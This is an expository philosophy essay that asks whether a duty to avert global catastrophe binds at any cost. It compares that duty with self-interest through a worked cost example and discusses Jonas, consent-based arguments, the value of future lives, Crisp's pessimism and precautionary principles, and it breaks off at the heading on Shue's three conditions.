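# The Duty to Avoid Catastrophe Whatever the Cost, Weighed against Self-Interest

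## The question, the two kinds of reason and a running example

Some philosophers believe people have a duty to avoid catastrophe, meaning a moral duty to prevent disasters that threaten a civilisation or a large share of humanity, even when prevention is expensive and the disaster may never come. Philosophers disagree about how much this duty can demand. On the strictest view, it holds at any cost. Another argument for the same precautions appeals to self-interest, since the disaster would kill or ruin most of the people who would pay to prevent it. Whether the two arguments support the same policy depends on how much prevention costs.

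The philosopher Stephen Haller framed the dispute in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* (2000). Some models of global systems predict catastrophe if certain human activities continue, but the models are uncertain. Some people argue for precaution anyway because, they say, we have an ethical obligation to avoid catastrophe "whatever the practical costs". Haller saw much merit in ethical arguments but noticed that they leave some people unmoved. For them he offered a wager argument, which rests on what is at stake and does not depend on trusting the models. His book *Apocalypse Soon?* (2002) used global warming, ozone depletion and population increase as cases.

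### Moral and prudential reasons

A reason for doing something, as the term is used here, is a fact that counts in favour of doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason to keep quiet. What a person ought to do all things considered depends on how such reasons weigh against each other.

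A moral reason comes from what we owe to others or from what is impartially good. A prudential reason comes from the agent's own interests. In *Morality and Prudence*, Fremstedal (2017) defines prudence minimally, as the rational pursuit of personal interest and happiness. Fremstedal also lists three increasingly demanding readings of morality: that we give other people's interests significant weight, that we give them at least as much weight as our own, and that we be fully impartial. How often morality and prudence conflict depends a good deal on which reading we adopt.

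Moral and self-interested reasons often don't conflict. A driver who replaces worn brakes protects both herself and the pedestrians she might otherwise hit. In *Morality and Practical Reasons*, Portmore gives an example where they do conflict. He has promised to meet a student on Friday afternoon but would rather take a nap. Morally he ought to go, prudentially he ought to sleep, and all things considered he ought to go. He then imagines that he cracks a tooth just before the meeting. The pain is excruciating, missing his usual dentist that afternoon will cost him thousands of dollars, and he has no way to warn the student. Portmore thinks the self-interested reason outweighs the moral one in this case, so on his view morality does not automatically prevail.

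Normative pluralists hold that a person morally ought to do one thing and prudentially ought to do another, and that there is no overall verdict about what the person ought to do. Portmore replies that ordinary speakers say "ought" without a qualifier, and that someone who knows both verdicts still seems to face the question of what they ought to do. The point about usage is weak evidence. The remaining question is harder to dismiss, because a government must either fund a programme or refuse it. A pluralist could answer that having to choose does not guarantee that there is a right choice.

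Duties are only some of the things we ought to do. Portmore says that he ought to send his mother flowers on Mother's Day but must at least send a card, and that he would deserve blame only if he failed to do even that. People who speak of a duty to avoid catastrophe mean that precaution is required in the same way as the card, so a government that neglects it does wrong. The duty is absolute if no cost can outweigh it, and a threshold duty if it holds only until the cost passes some limit.

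People can also have a reason to act without being moved by it. Haller's unmoved people may have a good moral reason to support precautions but not act on it. A prudential argument might give them a further reason, or it might only motivate them to do what they already had enough reason to do.

### Whose self-interest

A prudential reason is always based on the interests of some person or group. In arguments about catastrophe, that may be one person, a nation or everyone now alive, and the answer depends on whose interests are meant.

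Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue mainly from Americans' interests. They imagine a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. By their cautious estimates, the United States would lose by paying for it alone, but a coalition of nations that shared the cost would gain.

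Counting everyone now alive can instead favour accepting danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who already exist count. He compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A moral argument that also counted people not yet born could support the opposite conclusion from the same probabilities.

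The calculation changes again for a single person. A woman of ninety has fewer years to lose than a man of twenty, and either might prefer that other people pay. This matters for Haller's project because the people unmoved by ethical arguments are individuals, and proof that a precaution benefits their country might not persuade them to contribute.

### What counts as a catastrophe

On 11 November 2000 a fire on a funicular train at Kaprun, in the Austrian Alps, killed 155 people. Austria observed two days of national mourning, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, contrasts it with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010, which few people would call a catastrophe. He misdates the fire to that same year. According to the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021*, 976 people died on Austrian roads in 2000. The correction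 helps his case, because it means that more than six times as many people died on the roads that year as in the fire.

So a death toll alone does not make a catastrophe. Stefánsson discusses three accounts of what does. According to the philosopher Martin Peterson, an outcome is catastrophic for an agent if its value to that agent is at or below a certain level. But it is hard to decide what counts as one outcome. If a government raises the speed limit and 155 more people die over four months, we may well treat those deaths as a single outcome of that decision, and then they could be a catastrophe too. Without such a decision, they look like many separate accidents.

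Ralph Keeney, who studied public attitudes to risk, compared risks instead of outcomes. When two risks have the same expected number of deaths, he considered the one with more possible deaths but a lower probability more catastrophic. By his test, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. This test requires exact probabilities, which nobody has for many of the threats people fear most. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, described a catastrophe as a harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. The Kaprun fire fits that description, unlike the steady toll of road deaths.

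Another of Stefánsson's examples suggests that concentrated deaths might be worse, not just more shocking, because much of the harm in a catastrophe comes from what the survivors can no longer do. A remote village has two doctors and would struggle to attract others. Under one option, exactly one of them dies. Under the other, either both die or neither does, with equal probability. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but only the second option could leave the village without a doctor.

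The debate over duty concerns disasters far larger than Kaprun. Shulman and Thornley use "global catastrophe" only for events that kill at least 5 billion people. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or permanent collapse. If humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, the event does not count, so a nuclear war could kill billions without being an existential catastrophe.

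### Risk, uncertainty and rules for choosing

Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of uncertainty when they are not. Russian roulette with one loaded chamber in six is a risk. Stefánsson uses "risk" more loosely and describes several grades of ignorance. Scientists can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike with good confidence. For climate catastrophe, he cites Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman's estimate of at least 10%, which is a floor rather than an exact figure. For human extinction caused by AI, he thinks the experts' numbers are guesses. Haller held that models of global systems can show which futures are possible but never which are probable, so all his cases involve severe ignorance. Someone who accepts the 10% floor knows much more about the climate than Haller's view allows.

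Where probabilities exist, the standard tool is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Someone who maximises expected value gives catastrophe no special status. Stefánsson points out that such a person would accept some small chance of human extinction in exchange for a 0.1% rise in world output. Many people recoil from that. He answers that we accept a slight chance of death when we cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill. The comparison is imperfect because the pedestrian risks only her own life.

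Maximin is the rule to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, which makes it attractive when none are available. A precautionary principle is any rule that calls for protection against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents such rules as one proposal for making decisions when the stakes are high and important information is missing.

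### The running example

Suppose a country of 100 million people faces a 2% chance, over ten years, of a disaster that would kill half of them. A programme would cut that chance to 1%. Each person's risk of dying in the disaster would then fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the expected number of deaths from 1 million to 500,000.

To compare this benefit with a price, economists use the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from what people say they would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, what they spend on bicycle helmets, and what extra wages they want for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to avert one death on average. At that figure, a cut of 0.5 percentage points is worth $50,000 per person. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, which would make it $71,000.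 Both sums are rough, because the cut in the example is fifty times the size of the 1-in-10,000 cuts that typically underlie such estimates, and few households could pay fifty times as much. The $50,000 is also not discounted, so later benefits count as much as immediate ones.

| Price a head | Price for the country | Value of the risk cut a head | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
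| $5,000 | $500 billion | $50,000 | $1 million |
| $50,000 | $5 trillion | $50,000 | $10 million |
| $500,000 | $50 trillion | $50,000 | $100 million |

At $5,000 per person, duty and national self-interest both favour the programme. Even a wholly selfish citizen could vote for a tax of that size, but she would not send the money voluntarily. Her $5,000 is one hundred-millionth of the budget, and if protection grew in proportion to spending, it would buy her about a twentieth of a cent's worth of safety.

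At $50,000 the citizens' gain equals their cost. Using the American figure for a statistical life would favour paying, and discounting would count against it. Someone who accepts the duty would probably pay, because they also consider other interests, such as those of foreigners and of people not yet born.

The price of $500,000 per person comes to $50,000 a year for ten years. In terms of national self-interest, the costs of paying outweigh the benefits by ten to one. Someone who believes the duty is absolute must hold that the country should pay if it possibly can, while someone who believes the duty has a threshold has to say where it lies. There are also moral reasons against paying, because the money would have to come from hospitals, schools and pensions, and some people would die as a result. Whether the country ought to pay is an open question at this point.

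Oddly, someone who strictly follows maximin would refuse the programme at every price, even $5,000. The programme lowers the chance of the disaster but does not remove it, so the worst outcome is 50 million deaths either way, and with the programme the money is gone too. If the programme removed the threat altogether, the same person would buy it at any price less terrible than the disaster.

Anyone deciding about the $500,000 has several judgements to make, and the order matters. The first is what the duty rests on and to whom we owe it, because that determines whose deaths count. The second is how good the evidence must be before the duty binds. The example supplies a 2% chance, but real threats seldom come with an agreed figure. There is little point in asking whether the duty has a limit until these questions are settled. Self-interest has to be assessed separately, for a named person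 or group, both where probabilities are available and where they are not. If it conflicts with duty, one of them has to give way. Anyone who wants the programme built also needs to decide whether to offer the public both arguments. An appeal to self-interest might persuade people who are unmoved by ethics, but it might also weaken the moral motive in everyone else.

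## What the duty rests on and to whom it is owed

Suppose the disaster in the running example would come from a laboratory that breeds dangerous viruses. One citizen supports the programme because the laboratory has no right to risk her life. Her neighbour supports it because the epidemic might spread and end humanity, and he cares about all the people who would then never live. Their reasons depend on different facts. Hers would not apply if the threat came from a volcano, since nobody would be wronging her, and he would have much less reason to support the programme if the disease could not cross the border.

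### Jonas and the existence of humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought the duty was new. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that earlier moralists dealt with relations between people alive at the same time, and never had to command that humanity should exist, because nobody had the power to end it until modern technology provided it.

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative requires each of us to act only on principles that we could will as universal law. This tests consistency, and Jonas noticed that a generation could pass the test while pursuing its own happiness in a way that prevents later generations from existing, because the idea of humanity ending contains no contradiction. He therefore proposed another imperative, which he worded in four ways. One requires that the effects of our actions be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The plainest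 is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He addressed it to public policy, since hardly any private act could endanger the species.

Jonas's book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979, contains a stricter rule. As quoted in a review in the Claremont Review of Books, it says that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole". *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* (Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020) distinguishes two duties, which correspond to "existence" and "essence". The first is that there should be human beings, and the second is that they should keep the capacity for a truly human life, which for Jonas includes the capacity to take responsibility. The happiness of future people matters too, but he ranks it below both duties. A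 future of contented people who had lost all sense of responsibility would therefore count as a disaster.

Jonas wanted more than an appealing rule. He tried to derive the duty from the nature of living things, in an argument that Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, and the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* both reconstruct. In outline:

1. A living thing survives only by constantly taking in new matter, and it can always fail. Its own continued existence is therefore an end for it, whether or not it is conscious.
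2. Human beings act on purposes, and they evolved from other living things. Purpose must therefore belong to nature itself.
3. A world that contains purposes is better than a world that contains none.
4. Whatever is good in itself and vulnerable has a claim on anyone with the power to protect or destroy it.
5. Human beings now have that power over life on Earth, and only they can recognise the claim. Without them there would be no responsibility in the world at all.

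Jonas concludes that our first duty is to make sure humanity continues.

The standard objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that no description of how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be. Steps 1 and 2 only describe how things are, and value enters at step 3, which Jonas called an axiom. Jonas answered that Hume's rule holds only if nature has no value, which is the point in dispute. His counterexample was a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he said, obliges the people around it to take care of it.

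The example is a good one, but it proves less than Jonas needs. People who see an abandoned baby may feel bound to help because they already believe that babies matter, in which case the "ought" was there before the observation. The baby also already exists. A duty to look after a child doesn't imply a duty to have one, and Jonas needs a duty to ensure that there are children a thousand years from now. Another problem is that the tuberculosis bacterium keeps itself going as persistently as we do. Jonas can rank it lower, but he can't derive that ranking from its striving. The French philosopher Paul Ricœur made a related complaint, which Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux report and partly resist. He argued that biology can show that life tends to continue itself, but that it takes something else to justify preserving human dignity.

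*A Defence of Hans Jonas' Critique of Modernity and Ethic of Responsibility* (Coyne, 2018) defends much of Jonas's system but concludes that its moral philosophy "does not attain the sought-after objective status". In 1972 Jonas himself had compared the claim that there ought always to be a human world with the claim that any world is better than none, and called both persuasive and undemonstrable. One can still accept the imperative as a starting point, as many people accept that cruelty is wrong without deriving it from anything, but then it gives someone who doesn't share it no reason to follow it.

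Jonas's imperative comes closer than any other ground to supporting "whatever the practical costs". He wrote that we must preserve the core of our humanity "at all costs", and that mankind has an unconditional duty to exist. He thought a person may in some circumstances have a right to commit suicide, but humanity never does. "Unconditional" here means that we may not choose extinction, and it doesn't follow that we must make any sacrifice, however large, to make extinction slightly less likely. Chernilo asks how much Jonas would demand of people who are too poor to lead a fully human life now, and whose escape from poverty may use up resources that later generations will need. He finds the question still open. Jonas's further rule, that we give bad forecasts priority over good ones, concerns when the duty applies and doesn't settle how much we must sacrifice either.

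### Risks that people impose on others

The citizen who objects to the laboratory can argue from consent, without a theory of nature. Her first premise is that nobody may expose others to grave harm without their free and informed consent, however much anyone gains by it. Her second is that some activities expose a great many people to catastrophe without such consent. She concludes that those who run such activities must make them safe or stop.

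*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) discusses a strict version of this argument by the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur. On their view, a man may play Russian roulette with his own head if he thinks it worth the risk, but he may not point the gun at someone who hasn't agreed, for any prize, even if the chance of killing them is one in many millions. Only another moral obligation could weigh against this duty. He would face a dilemma, for example, if firing the gun were the only way to save a third person's life.

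So on this view, "whatever the cost" means whatever the loss of profit or convenience. Lost lives still count against the victim's claim, including the deaths that would follow if the $500,000-a-head programme took money from hospitals.

Road traffic is a difficult case because cars expose thousands of innocent people to death every day, through crashes and pollution, and governments allow it because making traffic completely safe would be enormously expensive. Some victims arguably consent by using the roads, but later generations who inherit the pollution do not. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar respond by keeping the moral obligation so strict that it forbids playing the game on an unwilling person even with a water pistol, while treating precaution as a political principle, which a community balances against its other goals. This describes what governments do, but it is less clear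 that it justifies them, since a victim might reasonably ask why a moral obligation should give way to cheaper transport.

It seems better to soften the premise. Most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it, and each would be worse off if everyone had a veto. An activity that enriches a few shareholders while endangering everybody has no such defence, so the consent ground is strongest where gains and dangers fall on different people. But considering how the gains are shared means weighing them, so the duty is no longer absolute.

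Another limit of this ground is that it covers only threats that somebody creates. It obliges the laboratory to stop, and perhaps to pay for any protection people need in the meantime, but it cannot oblige anyone to build a defence against asteroids.

### The value of future lives

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would also prevent the rest of human history. He thought most people believe the reverse.

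Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, turn this thought into a calculation. Their case for reducing the risk of extinction needs four premises:

1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. Joy and suffering matter equally whenever they occur.
3. If humanity died out, the loss of future people's lives would be a loss of something good.
4. We can make extinction less likely.

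The conclusion is that reducing the risk does far more good than most other things we could do. The argument that morality requires us to reduce it rests on a further claim, that an action is a duty if it brings very large benefits with little personal sacrifice.

For the first premise, they suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is 10 million × 10 billion × 0.001, or 100 trillion. They use an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would halve this century's risk of an extinction-level impact, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying 100 trillion by that reduction of one in two million gives an expected 50 million lives saved, at $400 each.

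The result depends almost entirely on the 0.1%, which looks cautious but already assumes that somebody deals with asteroids and every other threat, and goes on doing so. At a constant risk of one in a million per century, asteroids alone would leave humanity about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten million centuries. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think humanity faces high risks should usually put a lower value on reducing them, because surviving this century gains us less if we are likely to die out in the next. If the risk were one in five in every century, humanity could expect to last about five centuries, which means 50 billion people, and the same asteroid defence would save 25,000 lives at $800,000 each. That is still far below the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million for a statistical life, but it is two thousand times the $400 estimate.

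A different objection to the third premise is that never being born harms no one, because someone who never exists has no interests to frustrate. This person-affecting view is broader than Bostrom's, since it gives weight to how well future people live, though not to whether they live at all. Greaves and colleagues concede that on this view extinction "would not be so bad". It would still kill everybody now alive, however. Even counting only those eight billion people, the asteroid defence saves 4,000 expected lives at $5 million each, which passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Extinction might also be bad for living people whom it does not kill. In *Everyday philosophy*, Warburton recounts an argument by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler about a world in which everyone lives a normal span but nobody can have children. Scheffler thinks much of what people do would lose its point, because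 it matters to them partly on the assumption that others will come after them.

The person-affecting view also faces a difficulty. Most of us believe we have reason not to create a child who would live in constant agony. But if miserable future lives count against the future and happy ones don't count for it, it seems we should want nobody to have children. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on a paper in which he denies that this follows, but anyone who holds the view still has to explain how to avoid that conclusion.

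Greaves and colleagues offer holders of person-affecting views another reason to care about the far future, which is that we can try to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind is blowing about a green. Once the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is one such hole. In others, people would still exist, but their circumstances would change more or less permanently, for example because the climate is hotter or because powerful AI systems endure indefinitely and pursue the wrong values.

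### The non-identity problem

Which people exist in the future depends on what we do now. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Parfit saw that a large public decision changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two everyone alive may be someone who would not otherwise have existed.

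Suppose a government burns cheap fuel for fifty years. Two hundred years later, its people live in a hot, poor country that will never recover. Their lives are hard but worth living. If the government had chosen the expensive fuel, other people would have lived there more comfortably, and these people would never have existed, so they cannot say the decision made them worse off. Yet the decision seems plainly wrong, and the non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining why. It differs from the objection about the unborn because here real people live in bad conditions.

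The problem weakens the consent ground most. It doesn't arise if the virus escapes next year, because the victims are alive now. But if waste leaks in three hundred years, the victims may owe their existence to the industry that poisoned them. A defender can answer that we sometimes wrong people without making them worse off. An airline that turns a passenger away because of his race wrongs him even if the plane later crashes and he would have died on it. The example shows that the defender's general point is right, but the comparison is imperfect because the passenger would have existed under either policy.

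The case for helping people who will exist "anyway" weakens too, unless we compare how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Someone who adds up the value of lives already does that, so the original future-lives argument is unaffected. Jonas's argument is also unaffected, because he directs the duty at what he calls the idea of Man. He says its foundation must be "independent of any idea of a right", as quoted in an essay in Philosophy World Democracy. A drawback is that nobody in particular can complain if we break the duty.

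### Past generations and the character of humanity

Besides the familiar appeals to present and future people, the philosopher Toby Ord offers two other grounds for the duty in *The Precipice* (2020). Neither depends on who will exist.

One argument for the duty rests on what we may owe past generations. Ord adopts the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Earlier generations built up the art, science and wealth that we enjoy, and some of their projects need many generations to complete. If people who benefit from this partnership owe it to their predecessors to continue it, a generation that let it end would fail in a duty to the dead.

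We can easily feel indebted to the dead for what they left us, but it is hard to say how they could gain or lose by what we do. Not everything they wanted deserves our loyalty, since many of them wanted empires and slaves. A debt for an inheritance also has a limit. A son who inherits the family house ought to look after it, but few people would say he must starve his children to repair the roof.

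Ord's second addition treats humanity as if it had a character. We can call a person reckless if she risks her life for a trivial pleasure, and Ord thinks a civilisation that neglects the threats to its own survival shows "a staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom". We ought not to have such vices, so we ought to take precautions. But recklessness is a vice because of the value of what it endangers, so someone who doubted that humanity's survival mattered would see no recklessness in risking it. This ground therefore probably reinforces the others more than it replaces them. Prudence also doesn't favour unlimited spending, because it is possible to be too cautious.

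He also mentions that our survival may have cosmic significance, because if we are the only rational beings in the universe, the chance to shape it for the better disappears with us. That would raise the stakes enormously, but nobody knows whether we are the only ones.

### Crisp's doubt

All of this assumes that extinction would be bad. Crisp, a philosopher at Oxford, questioned this in a short essay for the *New Statesman* in 2021, and developed the argument in *Pessimism about the Future*. He imagines an asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from ever evolving again. The impact would cut short many good lives, but it would also end a great deal of agony and prevent much more.

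People usually judge the result by weighing the good against the bad, but Crisp suspects that some suffering cannot be outweighed. His example is an hour of torture by electric shock, with its terror, humiliation and despair. He thinks it is as reasonable to say that no amount of happiness could make up for that hour as to say that some amount could. If none could, and the future contains even one such hour, it would be better if the asteroid hit. Crisp doesn't claim that it would be better, only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or indecision. He wants people to think harder about the question before spending heavily on survival.

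One difficulty is where to draw the line between pain that happiness can outweigh and pain that it can't. In a series of hours that begins with the pain of a hangnail and ends with the torture, each very slightly worse than the last, a few extra volts must at some point push the pain over that line. Crisp replies that we know some men are bald without knowing which hair made the difference. This answers the worry about vagueness, but it doesn't explain how so slight an increase in pain could matter so much. The entire future of life on Earth would depend on the borderline case, while little depends on whether a borderline man is bald.

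Crisp also considers someone who may live happily for as long as she likes if she suffers 3,600 separate seconds of the torture, spaced far apart. Dying to avoid those seconds seems like a mistake, even though they add up to an hour. Crisp answers that the dread and degradation of torture take time to develop, so isolated seconds would lack part of what makes torture so bad. His reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on exactly how the suffering is spread over time.

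*Anti-life Ethics*, an opinion column from the Mises Institute, accuses Crisp of judging the world from outside, as if he were God, a standpoint it considers unfit for human beings. This objection goes too far, because it would also rule out the impartial standpoint that Greaves and colleagues take when they count people who may live a billion years from now. Anyone who takes that standpoint toward future people must also take it toward people who are tortured.

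Crisp himself supplies a better answer when he allows that some experience might be so good that no amount of suffering could outweigh it, and that optimism on this basis would be no less reasonable than his pessimism. His argument then leaves us undecided, which makes extinction a poor choice because nobody can reverse it. Crisp could reply, correctly, that more people will be tortured while we wait. But the catastrophes we face are seldom instant. A pandemic or a nuclear war would kill many of its victims slowly, and a collapse would leave survivors to endure hunger and violence for generations. Someone who gives absolute priority to preventing agony has strong reasons to prevent such catastrophes. Crisp's doubt therefore seriously challenges the duty to avoid painless extinction but is a much weaker objection to the duty to avoid catastrophe.

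### What each ground implies for the example

At $500,000 per person, the programme costs $100 million for each expected life it saves among people now alive. Future lives change that figure only if the disaster might end humanity. With 100 trillion future people at stake, the cost would fall to $10 million per life, the point at which the citizens themselves break even, even if only about one such disaster in 220,000 ended humanity. If one in a thousand did, the cost would fall to about $50,000 per life. With only 50 billion future people at stake and the same one-in-a-thousand chance, the cost would be $50 million per life, and the programme would still look too expensive.

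Jonas's imperative does not clearly apply to a disaster that kills half of one country unless the disaster also threatens humanity as a whole. The consent ground applies in full if the threat comes from the laboratory, but not at all if it comes from a volcano. So the appeals that sound most absolute may not cover this case, and the one that can justify the largest sums depends on a probability that the example does not give.

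| Ground | To whom we owe the duty | Extinction, collapse or both | Support for "whatever the cost" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas's imperative | The idea of humanity, and no particular person | Extinction, and any collapse that permanently destroys the capacity for a truly human life | Yes in Jonas's wording, but his derivation is doubtful and he sets no limit on sacrifice |
| Imposing risk without consent | The people at risk, though non-identity weakens the claims of distant generations | Both, if people create the threat | Only in the strict version, which also condemns road traffic; other moral duties can still compete |
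| Value of future lives | Nobody in particular, or future people whoever they are | Both, if the collapse is permanent | No, though it can justify very large costs |
| Lives of people now alive | Everyone now alive | Both | No |
| Partnership with the past | Earlier generations | Both | No, since a debt for an inheritance has limits |
| Humanity's virtues | Nobody; it concerns our own character | Both | No, since prudence also rules out excessive caution |

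## When an uncertain threat is enough to bind us

People need to know when the duty applies, whatever its basis. If they had to wait for proof, they would often learn of their duty too late to act, but if every alarm were enough, they would give up a great deal to prevent disasters that were never going to happen.

### The three parts of a precautionary principle

Precautionary principles come in many wordings, but the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in all of them. The damage condition describes the feared harm. The knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the causal connection between an activity and that harm. The remedy is what they must do once both conditions hold. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain and build on this analysis in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*.

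A rule might require a laboratory that breeds viruses to seal its rooms better if an experiment could start a deadly epidemic and there is some evidence that the virus could escape. If we change the damage condition from a deadly epidemic to any illness, the rule also covers laboratories that handle the common cold. If we change the knowledge condition from some evidence to proof, it covers almost no laboratories until a virus has escaped. If bare possibility is enough, even a laboratory that works with baker's yeast has to comply, since nobody can prove that yeast will never become lethal. If the remedy is closure instead of better seals, the laboratory has to shut down on the same evidence.

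The best-known official wordings differ in these ways. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, covers threats of serious or irreversible damage, and forbids governments to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. Turner and Hartzell note that a government can do nothing and still comply, as long as it gives some other excuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, and requires precautions even if scientists have not fully established the causes. The requirement itself doesn't specify who must take the precautions, or how much precaution is too much.

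"Precaution" is ambiguous. Turner and Hartzell distinguish giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm if it comes, and arranging in advance to repair it. The laboratory could stop the experiment, improve its seals, stockpile a vaccine or set up a fund to treat victims. These measures differ enormously in cost, so people who agree that the laboratory must "take precautions" may still disagree widely about what it must do.

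The knowledge condition is the hardest part of the rule to set. If it is too weak, every activity triggers the rule, but a condition that is too strict stops people from using the rule until they have most of the evidence they wanted a rule to do without. Ignorance also makes it harder to choose a remedy, because the laboratory can't tell whether to replace its door seals or its air filters until somebody works out how the virus would get out. Manson himself objected to the version that requires precaution against any barely possible catastrophe, because the precaution might just possibly cause a catastrophe too.

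### Jonas's priority for bad forecasts

Jonas had a rule for uncertain forecasts as well as an imperative to preserve humanity. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, as quoted by Turner and Hartzell, he wrote that we should give the prophecy of doom "greater heed than the prophecy of bliss". He feared that uncertainty would otherwise leave our responsibility to the future without any effect. His fear is reasonable, because people who would prefer not to act can nearly always find a more cheerful forecast.

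Jonas called this a primitive statement of the rule. It needs to require at least that the bad forecast be well grounded, because otherwise anyone with a frightening story could stop any project. It also needs to specify how much more heed a bad forecast should get than a good one, which Turner and Hartzell complain that Jonas never does.

The weight given to each forecast can matter a good deal. Suppose two equally competent teams study the laboratory. One puts the chance of disaster at 4% and the other at zero, and the programme would halve the chance. Equal weights give 2%, as in the running example, and the programme is worth $50,000 a head. If the citizens give the bad forecast three times the weight of the good one, the chance becomes 3% and the programme is worth $75,000. If they ignore the good forecast altogether, it is worth $100,000. Jonas's rule can therefore turn a programme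 that breaks even into a clear bargain. But even the most extreme reading of the rule doesn't justify $500,000 here if the citizens then compare costs and benefits in the ordinary way.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of the rule argue that anyone who systematically discounts reassuring evidence will end up with a distorted picture of the world, and may do more harm than good. Others answer that scientists who want the truth and regulators who want to prevent harm can properly use different standards. That seems right as long as nobody confuses the two. The scientists can report that the evidence points to 2% while the government plans for 4%, but the government shouldn't announce 4% as the scientific finding.

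### Gardiner's core principle

Jonas's rule is for deciding which forecast to favour. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, wanted a rule for choosing what to do, and he started from maximin.

Maximin is a poor rule for most choices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the other yields 15 in the first and 5 in the second. Someone who follows maximin takes the first option because its worst outcome, 6, is better than the other's, 5. She takes it even if the first scenario has a 99% chance of occurring, although its expected value is then 6.99 and the other option's is 14.9.

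The political philosopher John Rawls knew this, but thought maximin rational in special circumstances. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own position in it. Any of them might end up at the bottom, and they couldn't change their minds later. Rawls argued that they should choose principles under which even the worst position is acceptable.

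Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, used Rawls's conditions to define a core use of the precautionary principle. People should choose by maximin when:

1. they lack information about the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt it;
2. they care little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.

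In a longer 2006 treatment, he added that the outcomes must be realistic, so only credible threats count. The choice between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5 fails the test, because the chooser knows the probabilities and would presumably like 15.

In Gardiner's everyday example, a homeowner buys insurance. She pays a premium she will hardly miss to avoid a loss she could not bear. This fits the second and third conditions well but the first less well, because people insure their houses even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the related view that the precautionary principle is better grounded in risk-avoidance, meaning extra attention to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are precise, than in a dislike of unknown probabilities.

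*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a direct reply to Gardiner, denies that his rule captures our intuitions about the central cases and offers a handful of practices from navigation instead. This is appealing, since a captain who slows down in fog or carries spare charts is taking a precaution without having to think that the probabilities are unknown or that only the worst case matters. But the criticism mainly counts against calling Gardiner's rule the "core" of precaution. The rule could still give good advice where its conditions hold, even if people also take precautions for other reasons.

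The second condition needs the most interpretation. In applying his rule to climate change, Gardiner relies on a widely accepted estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world output. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent loss of that size would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. People could well care little about a two-year delay when the alternative may be a catastrophe. But how little they care depends partly on their characters. A generation fond enough of its comforts could escape the rule by caring a great deal, which would be absurd when other people will suffer the catastrophe. The condition should probably concern what people could reasonably mind losing.

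According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh the risk of them. This makes the rule far more demanding, because it can now require large sacrifices for the sake of precaution. The people who make those sacrifices must still be left with an acceptable life, since the guaranteed minimum must itself be acceptable.

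### Shue's three conditions

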